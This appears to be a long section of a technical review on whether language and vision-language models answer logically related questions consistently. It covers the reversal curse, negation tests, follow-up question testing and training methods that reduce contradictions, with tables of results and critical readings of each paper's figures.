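To test GPT-4 on real facts, the researchers asked it for the parents of 1,000 celebrities. It named 79% of the parents, which gave 1,573 parent-child pairs. They then asked it to name a child of each parent, and it named the celebrity in only 33% of cases, even though one correct answer in ten attempts counted as a success. For example, GPT-4 correctly named Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but couldn't name her son.

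The 33% is a form of conditional accuracy, because the test includes only pairs for which GPT-4 had already named the parent. GPT-4 could miss without contradicting itself, since the prompt allowed it to answer "I don't know", and it could also have named one of Tom Cruise's siblings. A model that can't recall a name may make no claim, unlike the SQuAD model that falsely answered "Kublai" to "Who died in 1285?"

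This experiment is also weaker evidence about the effect of word order than the one with invented people, because nobody outside OpenAI knows exactly what was in GPT-4's training data. GPT-4 might also have learned to withhold information about private individuals. To check this, Berglund and colleagues tested Llama-1 models that had not been trained to do this, and they were also much better at naming the parent.

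### Causes and remedies

A standard language model learns by predicting the next word from the words before it. Berglund and colleagues suggest that when a model trains on "A is B", the update may store information about B with A, because that helps the model predict B. The update does not reward storing information about A with B.

*An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) supports this explanation by comparing models with different training objectives. GLM, which learns by filling in blanks in a text, got about 80% right on a reversal task on which Llama got 0%. The two models also differ in other ways, so this comparison alone can't isolate the effect of the training objective. But a fine-tuning method called BICO raised Llama's own accuracy by about 70 points, which strengthens the case that the training objective is part of the cause.

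In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained models on every text twice, once forwards and once with the word order reversed. They kept certain strings, such as names, intact, so the model still read "Daphne Barrington" and not "Barrington Daphne". With the same total computation, their models did far better than standard ones on reversal tasks. They also argue that more text from the internet won't solve the reversal curse, because many facts are so rare that they may only ever appear in one order.

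All these results are from 2023 and early 2024. They explain a weakness in how models learn facts, but they don't measure how often current models fail.

### Why reading comprehension is different

The last column of the GPT-3 table shows that the reversal curse is a failure to retrieve facts from training. When the prompt contained the fact, even the smallest GPT-3 model, with 350 million parameters, reversed all 30 statements of one kind and 29 of the 30 statements of the other kind.

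SQuAD always gives the model the paragraph, so the models of 2017 and 2018 did not have to recall Zhenjin's death from memory. The reversal curse therefore doesn't explain why they got only about 70% of the implied subject questions right. Their training could, for instance, have taught them to rely on the usual form of a question.

Even with the fact available, a model can still fail to reverse some relations. The GPT-3 test used sentences whose two sides were joined by "is", so the model only had to swap them. Turning "F is in front of K" into "K is behind F" also requires changing the relation, and the vision-language model Molmo usually failed to do this even when its reasoning included the first statement.

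### Negation, "and" and "or"

Other tests derive new questions with the basic operations of logic. Ghosh, Hasan and colleagues (2024), in *Logical Consistency of Large Language Models in Fact-Checking*, ask language models whether claims are true, both singly and in combination. If f(p) is the model's verdict on a claim p, a consistent model satisfies

f(not p) = not f(p)

f(p and q) = f(p) and f(q)

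f(p or q) = f(p) or f(q).

A model that accepts "Paris is in France" and "Rome is in Italy" should also accept the two joined by "and". The test does not cover implication, where one claim follows from another.

Average consistency was 0.74, and fine-tuning raised it to 0.88. The first figure is only 0.07 above the 0.67 that a model would score by calling every claim true, if the three rules counted equally. Such a model would always satisfy the rules for "and" and "or" but never the rule for negation.

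Ghosh and colleagues make their negated claims by replacing the true object with a false one. The results are not strict negations, because a model can reject both "Paris is the capital of France" and "Lyon is the capital of France" without contradicting itself.

Jang, Kwon and Lukasiewicz (2022), in *BECEL*, test something closer to true negation. They took questions about short passages from the yes/no dataset BoolQ and reversed their meaning by adding a word such as "not" or substituting an antonym. They used only questions whose right answer was "yes", had people check that the meaning had changed, and removed ambiguous items, which left 401 questions. A model counts as inconsistent if it gives the same answer to both versions.

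| Model | Same answer to question and negation | Different answers to question and paraphrase |
|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 87.2% | 20.5% |
| BERT-large | 77.3% | 16.5% |
| GPT-2 base | 85.8% | 12.8% |
| RoBERTa-base | 43.5% | 13.5% |
| RoBERTa-large | 40.8% | 10.2% |

Guessing would give 50% in both columns, so BERT and GPT-2 did much worse than chance on negations, though they were fairly stable on paraphrases. This is the pattern to expect from a model that gives similar replies to similar wording. The passage contained the fact, so the models didn't need to recall it.

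Some newer models still handle negation inconsistently. *Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026) reports results from July 2026 for OpenAI's GPT-5.4. Without worked examples in the prompt, the model's consistency was 86% on propositional logic and 84% on common fallacies about "if" statements, but only 50% on nested negations such as "it is not the case that X is not Y". The test uses reformulations of artificial problems written from templates, so it is closer to paraphrasing than to deriving a new question from an answer. Explicit reasoning helped most with nested negation and the fallacies, but introduced a new kind of failure on statements with quantifiers such as "all" and "some".

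### Follow-up questions built from a system's own answer

QAAskeR, the software testing method by Chen and colleagues, takes a system's answer and derives what else the system should say to be consistent with it. It doesn't need an answer key because it doesn't check whether the first answer was right.

The method first combines the question and the system's answer into a statement, negating the statement if the answer was "no". It then builds a follow-up question in one of three ways, shown here for the SQuAD paragraph about Zhenjin.

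| Type of question | System's question and answer | Follow-up question | Expected answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open to open | When did Zhenjin die? 1285 | Who died in 1285? | includes Zhenjin |
| Open to yes/no | When did Zhenjin die? 1285 | Did Zhenjin die in 1285? | yes |
| Yes/no to open | Did Zhenjin die in 1285? yes | Who died in 1285? | includes Zhenjin |

Simple grammar rules are enough to write a yes/no follow-up question. For an open question, QAAskeR picks noun and adjective phrases from the statement as possible answers, and the language model UniLM generates a question for each. Some of these questions are bad, so QAAskeR combines each one with its intended answer to form a new statement, and keeps the question only if that statement shares enough words with the original (a score above 0.7).

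The system under test then answers the follow-up. QAAskeR drops common words such as "the" from the expected answer, matches each remaining word to the most similar word in the system's answer, and averages the similarities. "The president of Egypt" and "Egyptian president" score (1.00 + 0.74) / 2 = 0.87. A score below 0.6 counts as a violation. This method tolerates different wordings but may miss contradictions between words with related meanings, such as two colors.

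"No" answers were harder to handle. If a system says that Kublai did not die in 1285, the original version of QAAskeR might ask who did not die that year, a question with countless right answers. The code release, *Artifact for the Paper "Testing Your Question Answering Software via Asking Recursively"*, records a correction from February 2023. QAAskeR now asks "Who died in 1285?" and reports a violation if the answer includes Kublai. This is safer than expecting one particular name because any number of people may have died that year.

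Chen and colleagues tested UnifiedQA on three datasets and found more violations when a follow-up changed the type of question than when it turned one open question into another. They suggest that UnifiedQA had learned which type of question to expect with each dataset, so a yes/no question about a SQuAD paragraph was unfamiliar. Some violations were answers in the wrong form, or failures to answer at all, rather than contradictions.

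Two people inspected samples of the violations and judged about 80% of them valid, meaning that at least one of the two answers was wrong. The "over 80% of valid cases" in the paper's abstract seems to refer to this share, not to the rate at which UnifiedQA contradicted itself. In a trial on Google Search in 2021, before its results included answers from large language models, 5 of 20 questions led to a violation. With so few questions, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 10% to 50%.

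*Knowledge Graph Driven Inference Testing for Question Answering Software* (2024) extends the approach to answers that follow from several others. If a system says that Zhenjin was Kublai's son and that Kublai was Tolui's son, it should also say that Tolui was Zhenjin's grandfather. QAAskeR can't generate the question about Zhenjin's grandfather because it can only rearrange the fact in a single answer.

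## Training models to be consistent

The most direct way to improve a model's answers to implied questions is to train it on such questions. Other methods generate the questions while the model trains, penalize contradictions in the loss (the number that training is meant to reduce), or reward answers that agree. Almost all of these methods raise scores on the kind of implied question used in training. Gains on other kinds are much smaller, and some papers don't measure them.

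### Adding implied questions to the training data

Ribeiro and colleagues retrained all seven of their models after adding one generated implication for each VQA or SQuAD training question that had one. To find out whether the models had learned more than the rules used to generate these implications, they also had crowd workers write some. The workers saw only a question and its answer, and wrote new questions whose answers would follow from these, whatever the image or paragraph. For VQA, the new answers had to be "yes" or "no". For SQuAD, Ribeiro and colleagues removed implications whose answers didn't appear in the original paragraph. This left 3,277 implications for VQA and 1,027 for SQuAD.

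Some of these resemble the rule-made ones. Others use patterns that the rules don't produce, such as negation, numbers written as words, and comparisons with "more" or "less". A few require common sense. If the buses in a picture are double-deckers, for example, the answer to "Do the buses have 2 levels?" is "yes".

The table gives each model's scores before and after the extra training. The first column of figures shows accuracy for the VQA models and F1 for the SQuAD models, and the other two columns show conditional accuracy.

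| Model | Original questions | Rule-made implications | Crowd-written implications |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAAA (VQA) | 61.5 → 60.8 | 72.7% → 94.4% | 73.0% → 75.6% |
| Count (VQA) | 65.2 → 64.8 | 75.0% → 94.1% | 73.8% → 77.3% |
| BAN (VQA) | 64.5 → 64.6 | 72.4% → 95.0% | 72.3% → 77.9% |
| BiDAF (SQuAD) | 77.9 → 76.4 | 72.1% → 79.1% | 68.2% → 70.9% |
| BiDAF with ELMo (SQuAD) | 81.3 → 80.7 | 72.9% → 81.2% | 70.7% → 70.6% |
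| R-Net (SQuAD) | 79.5 → 79.5 | 70.9% → 79.8% | 66.5% → 68.1% |
| Mnemonic Reader (SQuAD) | 81.5 → 81.3 | 72.2% → 81.5% | 68.7% → 73.9% |

BAN gained 22.6 points on the rule-made implications but only 5.6 on the crowd-written ones. On average, the three VQA models gained 21.1 and 3.9 points respectively, so the gain on crowd-written implications was less than a fifth as large. The SQuAD models gained 8.4 and about 2.4 points, and Mnemonic Reader accounts for more than half of the crowd-written gain. With only 1,027 crowd-written questions, a change of one or two points could be chance.

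The gain on new patterns may be even smaller, because Ribeiro and colleagues group them with crowd-written questions that resemble the rule-made ones.

Scores near 95% on the rule-made questions could also come partly from a shortcut. The rules often use a strange word as the wrong answer, as in "Is this an unchristian home?", so a model could learn to answer "no" to strange questions without using the picture. Ribeiro and colleagues warn that the added data may introduce new biases. Testing the retrained models without images would have shown whether this shortcut is one of them.

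They also tested SAAA on GQA, which doesn't allow the image features that Count and BAN use. Its consistency rose from 59.3% to 64.7%, while its accuracy fell slightly, from 41.4% to 40.4%. They don't state which dataset they trained it on. The low accuracy suggests VQA, since Hudson and Manning's MAC model scored 39.8% on GQA after training only on VQA. If so, the 5.4-point rise would be good evidence that training on one set of rules can help with another. But GQA's consistency score is easy to raise by other means. Hudson and Manning's network that never saw the image scored 68.68%, higher than SAAA's 64.7%, although the two papers may have calculated consistency differently.

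*Logic-Guided Data Augmentation and Regularization for Consistent Question Answering* (Asai and Hajishirzi, 2020) applies the same approach to text questions about comparisons and causes. It creates some new training questions by adding "not" to an existing question or replacing a word with its opposite. For example, if the sun appears larger from Mercury than from Earth, the answer to where it appears smaller is Earth. It creates others by joining two questions about causes. For example, if a tsunami makes wood wetter, and wetter wood weathers more, then a tsunami leads to more weathering.

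The table shows how often the language model RoBERTa's answers broke these rules. WIQA has questions about causes, QuaRel has questions about physical comparisons, and the HotpotQA questions compare two people or things.

| Dataset | Ordinary training | With generated questions | With generated questions and a consistency loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| WIQA | 12.0% | 6.0% | 5.8% |
| QuaRel | 19.2% | 13.3% | 10.3% |
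| HotpotQA | 65.2% | 6.3% | 7.2% |

Random guessing between two names would break the HotpotQA rule half the time, so the 65.2% violation rate suggests that RoBERTa often gave the same name for a question and its reversal. Training on only 3,538 generated questions corrected this. However, the same operations generated the questions used to measure violations, so the result doesn't show how the model would handle other forms of reversal.

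Asai and Hajishirzi also tried adding paraphrases instead of logical questions, to check that the improvement didn't come from having more data. On WIQA, violations stayed at about 12%, but on QuaRel paraphrases alone cut them from 19.2% to 14.5%, nearly as much as the logical questions did (13.5% in the same comparison). Their conclusion that paraphrases bring no notable improvement therefore holds for WIQA but not for QuaRel. QuaRel has only about 2,000 training questions, so extra data of almost any kind may help.

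### Generating implied questions during training

Hand-written rules cover only the patterns their writers thought of, so two groups trained a neural network to generate implied questions and ran it while training a VQA model.

The Consistency Teacher Module of Ray and colleagues has a question generator and a consistency checker. The generator takes an image, a question and the correct answer, and produces a related question. For "Who is on court?" with the answer "man", it produced "Is tennis court empty?". The VQA model answers the new question, and the checker classifies the two question-answer pairs as consistent, inconsistent or unrelated. If the checker classifies them as consistent and the VQA model gave its answer a probability above 0.7, the model trains on that answer as if it were known to be correct.

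In all other cases the model learns nothing from the question. Ray and colleagues reason that when an answer is inconsistent, the right one is unclear. But if a "yes" really contradicts the source answer, the right answer must be "no", so the method discards some of its most useful cases and mostly reinforces answers the model already gives.

The checker makes many mistakes on data unlike its training data. Ray and colleagues trained it on the logical part of ConVQA, which was generated from templates, and created inconsistent pairs by flipping yes/no answers and swapping objects. It classified 90% of logical pairs correctly, but only 64% when the test included commonsense pairs (guessing would give 33%). They therefore used only its most confident judgments, about 70% of which were right. In one example, the source question established that a man had worn sneakers, the generator asked "Where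 is this photo?", and the checker classified the answer "street" as consistent. Goel and colleagues object that the two questions are unrelated.

The table shows the share of ConVQA sets in which the VQA model answered every question correctly, with its accuracy over all questions in parentheses.

| Extra training | Logical sets | Commonsense sets |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.25% (70.34%) | 26.13% (60.03%) |
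| Commonsense questions | 34.54% (69.48%) | 26.39% (60.07%) |
| Logical and commonsense questions | 54.68% (83.16%) | 24.70% (59.60%) |
| The same, with the teacher module | 54.60% (82.79%) | 25.94% (60.78%) |
| Logical, commonsense and Visual Genome questions | 36.40% (70.94%) | 25.22% (59.56%) |
| The same, with the teacher module | 51.41% (81.37%) | 27.49% (60.15%) |

Training on the template-made questions raised the score on the logical sets by 18.43 points but lowered it on the commonsense sets by 1.43 points. The best result on the commonsense sets is only 1.36 points above the model without extra training. If each of the 1,590 test images has one set, that is about 22 more sets, which could easily be chance. The teacher module did help when ordinary questions from Visual Genome were added. Those questions removed almost all the gain on the logical sets, and the module restored most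 of it.

Even on the logical sets, training did not make the model's answers more closely connected. After training, the model answered 83.16% of the questions correctly. With an average of 3.44 questions per set, independent errors at that accuracy would leave about 53% of sets fully correct (0.8316^3.44), and the model got 54.68%. Before training, its share of fully correct sets was about six points above what independent errors would give. The accuracy gained on these questions from the extra training is enough to explain the rise in fully correct sets.

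IQ-VQA, by Goel and colleagues, trains the question generator and the VQA model together in a cycle:

1. The VQA model answers a source question.
2. The generator receives the question, the model's scores for all possible answers, and a setting that selects logical equivalence, necessary condition or mutual exclusion. It writes an implied question of that kind.
3. The VQA model answers the implied question, and training adjusts it towards the right answer.

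Goel and colleagues added the setting because a generator that received only the desired answer, "yes" or "no", tended to write necessary-condition questions, the easiest kind with the answer "yes". The generator learns by imitating the questions that Ribeiro and colleagues' rules produce. A filter removes any generated question that isn't very similar to the rule-made one. The cycle begins only after several thousand steps of ordinary training, when the model's answers have improved.

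Goel and colleagues created the VQA-Implications dataset for testing. They drew 10,500 questions at random from the VQA v2 validation set, and annotators wrote an implication of each kind, which produced 30,963 questions. The table compares the cycle with ordinary augmentation, which means further training on the questions generated by rules.

| Model | Questions tested | Before | Ordinary augmentation | IQ-VQA |
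|---|---|---|---|---|
| BUTD | Rule-made | 65.3% | 93.1% | 88.1% |
| | Human-written | 67.1% | 74.2% | 74.4% |
| BAN | Rule-made | 69.0% | 87.6% | 89.6% |
| | Human-written | 66.6% | 74.3% | 74.6% |
| Pythia | Rule-made | 70.0% | 89.7% | 88.7% |
| | Human-written | 70.9% | 76.2% | 76.6% |

The more elaborate method of Goel and colleagues does about as well as simply adding the questions to the training data. They argue that it generalizes better because it scores higher on the human-written questions for all three models, but the difference is only 0.1 to 0.4 points. Such a small difference is not surprising, since the generator learned from the same rules and the filter keeps its questions close to them.

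Both methods gain 5 to 8 points on the human-written questions, more than Ribeiro and colleagues' models gained on theirs. But VQA-Implications contains the same three kinds of implication as the training data, whereas Ribeiro and colleagues' workers could write any kind of implication. If the right answers follow the same pattern as in the rule-made data, a model that always answers "yes" would get two thirds of VQA-Implications right. BUTD and BAN scored no higher than this baseline before consistency training and about 8 points above it afterwards.

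Some errors in the rules carried over to the generator. When the answer to a counting question was 0, the generator wrote a question about whether there were any people and labeled it a logical equivalence, a label for which the training data expects the answer "yes".

Training on implications also made the models slightly more robust to rewording. Accuracy on paraphrases of correctly answered questions rose by 1.6 to 3.1 points, although the training included no paraphrases.

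### Penalizing contradictions in the loss

Adding questions to the training data teaches a model the right answer to each one separately. Changing the loss function can instead train the model to give consistent answers to two related questions.

SQuINT, by Selvaraju and colleagues, encourages consistency indirectly by penalizing the squared difference between the model's attention weights for a reasoning question and for its sub-question. For example, the model's attention should fall on the same part of the image for "Is the man airborne?" as for a question about whether his feet are on the ground. Two other loss terms train the model to answer both questions correctly.

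For Pythia, SQuINT raised conditional accuracy on the sub-questions to 76.84%, barely above the 76.20% reached by ordinary training on them. On the balanced sub-questions, where common answers help less, accuracy barely changed, from 75.67% to 75.76%. Accuracy on all sub-questions rose to 73.24%, which is 3.6 points below the conditional accuracy. The gap was the same after ordinary training, so training the model to attend to the same image regions for both questions did not make its answers depend on each other more.

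Tascon-Morales and colleagues penalize contradictions directly. Suppose one question-answer pair implies another. Let π₁ be the probability that the model gives to the first answer (the sufficient condition) and π₂ the probability that it gives to the second (the necessary condition). Their implication loss is

L = −(1 − π₂) · log(1 − π₁) − π₁ · log π₂.

The first term is large when the model assigns the sufficient condition a probability close to 1 but the necessary condition a clearly lower one. The second is large when the model assigns the necessary condition a probability close to 0 but the sufficient condition a clearly higher one.

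Take "The horse is white", which implies "The horse is not brown". If a model gives the first a probability of 0.9 and the second only 0.2, the loss is

−0.8 · log 0.1 − 0.9 · log 0.2 = 1.84 + 1.45 = 3.29.

If π₂ rises to 0.9, the loss falls to

−0.1 · log 0.1 − 0.9 · log 0.9 = 0.23 + 0.09 = 0.33.

The loss depends on the direction of the implication. "White" implies "not brown", but a horse that isn't brown may well be black, so a model that gives "white" a probability of 0.2 and "not brown" 0.9 has a loss of only 0.04.

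But the model can also reduce the penalty by giving up the first answer. If π₂ stays at 0.2 and π₁ falls from 0.9 to 0.1, the loss is 0.25, which is even lower than when the model corrected its second answer. Both answers come from the training data and are right, so the model would become consistent by getting both questions wrong. For this reason, Tascon-Morales and colleagues add the implication loss, multiplied by a weight λ, to the ordinary loss for wrong answers. As they increased λ, consistency kept rising, while accuracy first rose and then slowly declined.

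Asai and Hajishirzi use a simpler loss. For a question and its reversal, it is the absolute difference between the logarithms of the two answers' probabilities. This suits equivalent questions, but they use a similar formula for chains of causes, where the links imply the conclusion but not vice versa. If a model gives each of two links a probability of 0.5 and the conclusion 0.9, the loss is |log 0.25 − log 0.9| = 1.28, although a conclusion can be more probable than the argument for it without any inconsistency. They found that adding the loss to training on the generated questions clearly helped on QuaRel, made hardly any difference on WIQA and slightly increased violations on HotpotQA.

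The implication loss requires knowing which answers imply which. Tascon-Morales and colleagues trained BERT on SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs labeled for whether one follows from the other, and then on their 2,000 hand-labeled pairs from VQA-Introspect. They used simple grammar rules to turn each yes/no question and its answer into a statement. They then used the trained model to label the rest of VQA-Introspect. Common causes of its errors were negation, unusual scenes such as a cat typing a text message, and questions that refer to the particular image, such as "is this animal real?".

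The table gives accuracy on VQA-Introspect and the share of implications that a model did not violate. CP-VQA is an earlier method that assumes every sub-question is entailed. The flipping methods reverse one answer in each contradictory pair, with no extra training.

| Model | Method | Accuracy | Implications not violated |
|---|---|---|---|
| BAN | Ordinary training | 67.14% | 69.45% |
| | SQuINT | 67.27% | 69.87% |
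| | CP-VQA | 67.18% | 69.52% |
| | Implication loss | 67.36% | 70.38% |
| LXMERT | Ordinary training | 75.10% | 76.24% |
| | Flip either answer at random | 69.67% | 75.99% |
| | Flip the first answer | 73.81% | 71.94% |
| | Flip the second answer | 65.82% | 87.56% |
| | Implication loss | 75.17% | 78.75% |

The implication loss raised LXMERT's consistency by 2.51 points without noticeably changing its accuracy. Flipping the second answer raised consistency the most by far, but it lowered accuracy by more than 9 points. Flipping the first answer made even consistency worse, probably because a main question has several sub-questions, and changing its answer can make it consistent with one sub-question but inconsistent with others.

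Tascon-Morales and colleagues also report that, for LXMERT, the loss removed 4,553 of 5,771 inconsistencies and introduced 1,562 new ones. Those counts imply a drop in the violation rate from 11.6% to 5.6%, but the table shows a drop from 23.8% to 21.3%. The counts must come from a different set of pairs or a different value of λ, and the table gives the more cautious estimate of the effect.

The method did better on medical images of the retina, where the relations between questions are known, so a language model doesn't have to predict them. The percentage of implications not violated rose from 89.95% to 95.78%, and accuracy rose from 81.15% to 83.59%. CP-VQA did nearly as well, with 94.20% and 83.49%, which suggests that its assumption about sub-questions fits this dataset better than it fits VQA-Introspect.

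Each of these tests took its implications from the same source as the training data. On VQA-Introspect, one BERT model labeled the relations for both training and testing, so pairs it wrongly labeled as implications count as implications in both.

### Rewarding agreement

In July 2026, *Be Consistent! Enhancing Robust Visual Reasoning in LVLMs with Consistency Constraints* introduced ConVBench and ConVLM, the newest of these methods for vision-language models. GPT-4.1 writes and answers two linked questions about each of 5,000 COCO photographs. No person checks the answers, and they are often wrong.

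ConVLM then uses reinforcement learning, in which a model tries out answers and learns from a score for each one. The score, or reward, is

r = accuracy + γ · agreement,

where accuracy is 1 if the answer matches GPT-4.1's and 0 otherwise, and γ is 0.5. Agreement is 1 if the model's answers to the two questions are both right or both wrong by the same standard. This gives four possible rewards.

| This answer | Answer to the other question | Reward |
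|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 1.5 |
| Right | Wrong | 1.0 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 0.5 |
| Wrong | Right | 0 |

The training algorithm, group relative policy optimization, compares answers to the same question with each other. The model answers each question eight times, and the algorithm converts each reward rᵢ into an advantage:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group) / (standard deviation of the group).

In a smaller group of four answers, one with each reward in the table, the mean reward would be 0.75 and the standard deviation 0.56, so the advantages would be 1.34, 0.45, −0.45 and −1.34. The algorithm makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. With γ below 1, a right answer always gets a higher reward than a wrong answer to the same question, whether the answer to the other question is right or wrong. The agreement term widens the difference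 when the other answer is right and narrows it when the other answer is wrong.

The paper describes agreement as a signal that doesn't depend on strict correctness, but its implementation calculates agreement from GPT-4.1's answers, so training on agreement alone still requires answers. This training pushes the model towards the right answer to one question as long as the model answers the other correctly more than half the time. Judging by its two ConVBench scores, Qwen2.5-VL-3B got about 62% of individual questions right before training. Agreement also gives some protection against GPT-4.1's errors. If both of GPT-4.1's answers are wrong and the model gets both questions right, the model still receives a reward of 0.5 for agreement.

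The ablation, which removes or changes one part at a time, used Qwen2.5-VL-3B. V*Bench is a separate test of 191 questions about images.

| Training | ConVBench, both right or both wrong | ConVBench, both right | V*Bench accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.89% | 33.23% | 64.39% |
| Full method | 69.34% | 64.44% | 80.21% |
| Without the accuracy reward | 67.12% | 61.74% | 75.51% |
| With γ lowered to 0.3 | 67.41% | 60.26% | 76.25% |
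| With questions from another dataset | 49.89% | 41.69% | 75.39% |

Most of the gain on ConVBench came from the new questions. Replacing them with 5,000 examples from another dataset lowered the two ConVBench scores by 19 and 23 points, out of total gains of 27 and 31. Reducing the agreement reward by lowering γ from 0.5 to 0.3 lowered the scores by about 2 and 4 points. The paper labels that row "w/o-Con", as if the reward had been removed. Removing it completely might lower the scores more, but the paper doesn't report that test.

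Ordinary fine-tuning on the same questions, with no agreement reward, did better on ConVBench than the full method, scoring 72.55% and 67.04%. However, it lowered accuracy on V*Bench to 57.72%, below the untrained model, and reinforcement learning was clearly better there. But V*Bench measures accuracy, not whether answers to linked questions agree. It is also small, so the 4 points that the higher value of γ seems to add correspond to about eight questions.

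ConVBench is a weak test of transfer because its questions come from a similar process to the training questions. The photographs are mostly from the same source, and both sets pair a yes/no question with a choice between two options. Before training, the model got exactly one question right in 58% of pairs, which suggests that it had particular trouble with one of the two forms. Simply training on thousands of examples of both forms would help with that.

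The rise in agreement also follows largely from the rise in accuracy. ConVLM-3B answered about 80% of the individual ConVBench questions correctly. If its errors were independent, its answers would agree on 63% to 68% of pairs, but they actually agreed on 69%. The larger ConVLM-7B reached 73.36% agreement and got both questions right in 66.83% of pairs. This put it ahead of Claude 3.7 Sonnet but behind GPT-4.1, which had written ConVLM-7B's training questions.

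Such gains may not extend to related questions. In BedBench, a fine-tuned model learned to count colors but not to use the counts to answer a related question.

### Training language models on their own statements

Language models can write statements and judge how they are related, so they can produce much of their own training data. Li, Shrivastava and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned Alpaca-30B on responses that had passed the model's own check. This method requires no labeled answers and can be repeated with the improved model. The gains extended to tasks outside the training data, including writing in new styles such as humor.

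The stricter measure of Rodriguez and colleagues gives a less favorable result. When they adapted the method to Gemma-2-2B, the correlation between its scores for producing and for checking answers fell from 0.76 to 0.73 for word categories, and from 0.58 to 0.55 for synonyms. Their own method, RankAlign, takes two candidate answers and trains the model to be more likely to say "yes" to the one it is more likely to produce, with the loss

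L = −log σ( β · [log P(yes for the likelier answer) − log P(yes for the other)] ),

where σ is the function 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ) and β controls how sharply the loss responds. With β = 1, a model that says "yes" with probability 0.5 to the likelier answer and 0.8 to the other has a loss of 0.96. If the two probabilities changed places, the loss would be 0.49. The loss uses no information about which answer is correct, and this may be why RankAlign made Gemma-2-2B worse at some tasks.

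Rodriguez and colleagues also tried the reverse, training the model to produce answers in the order that its checks ranked them. For word categories, this raised the correlation to 0.87 and the share of answers classified correctly by rank from 83.7% to 90.2%, but for synonyms the correlation fell to 0.47. Whether to change the answers or the checks depends on which are more accurate, and that varies by task.

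Deductive closure training decides which statements to treat as true by considering several related statements together. In *Deductive Closure Training of Language Models for Coherence, Accuracy, and Updatability*, Akyürek, Akyürek and colleagues (2024) have a model write statements that follow from or contradict a first statement, and estimate the probability that each is true. The method then finds the most probable combination of true and false labels that fits these relations, and trains the model on the result.

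For example, suppose a model gives a probability of 0.6 to "Emperor Meiji was the last Japanese emperor" and 0.9 to the statement that he was the first emperor of modern Japan. These statements can't both be true. Accepting only the first has a probability of 0.6 · 0.1 = 0.06, accepting only the second 0.4 · 0.9 = 0.36, and rejecting both 0.4 · 0.1 = 0.04. The method picks the most probable option, so it labels the first statement false even though the model gave it a probability of 0.6.

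Akyürek and colleagues tested this on Llama-2-7B with CREAK, a dataset of claims to judge as true or false. Accuracy rose from 71.7% to 83.5%. Training only on the model's own initial statements, without any implications, raised it to 80.0%, so most of the gain did not require them. They then used 250 pairs of similar claims, one true and one false, such as that the actress Zendaya grew up in the US and that she grew up in Scotland. The "both called false" column in the table follows from the accuracy and the other two figures.

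| Training | Both called true | Both called false | Both judged correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.4% | 18.4% | 36.8% |
| Initial statements only | 20.4% | 28.8% | 47.6% |
| With contradictions | 12.0% | 36.8% | 47.6% |
| With implications and contradictions | 19.2% | 27.6% | 49.6% |

Training on contradictions cut the share of pairs in which the model accepted both claims by about two thirds. But the model judged no more pairs correctly than it did after training on the initial statements alone. Mostly, it switched from calling both claims true to calling both false. Calling both false isn't contradictory, because Zendaya could have grown up in a third country, but one of the two verdicts is still wrong.

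The same method partly overcame the reversal curse. Llama-2-7B answered 2.2% of the reversed questions correctly after ordinary fine-tuning on facts about celebrities' parents, and 48.3% after deductive closure training. For facts linking people to descriptions, the reversed scores rose only from about 3% to between 11% and 16%. Akyürek and colleagues achieved these gains by having the model write implications from a general instruction that didn't mention reversal.

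*When Form Changes but Logic Doesn't* (October 2026) tests transfer more directly. It introduces LoGIST, a training method based on logical structure, and uses it to train Llama-3.1-8B on only artificial problems with "if … then" statements. It then rewrites test problems in equivalent forms absent from training, such as changing "if P then Q" to "not P, or Q". The table shows how often the model's answer changed, averaged over four kinds of rewriting. PPO is an older reinforcement learning algorithm.

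| Training algorithm | Without LoGIST | With LoGIST |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 20.3% | 15.8% |
| PPO | 31.0% | 15.3% |
| Group relative policy optimization | 35.6% | 19.8% |

LoGIST roughly halved inconsistency under both reinforcement learning algorithms, and it helped with every kind of rewriting. The reduction was this large partly because models trained with these algorithms were much less consistent to begin with. Supervised fine-tuning without LoGIST was already about as consistent as group relative policy optimization with it. The rewritten problems keep the same answers as the originals, so they test consistency across equivalent wordings. A model could pass this test and still fail to infer from "red" that the answer to "Is the rose white?" is "no".
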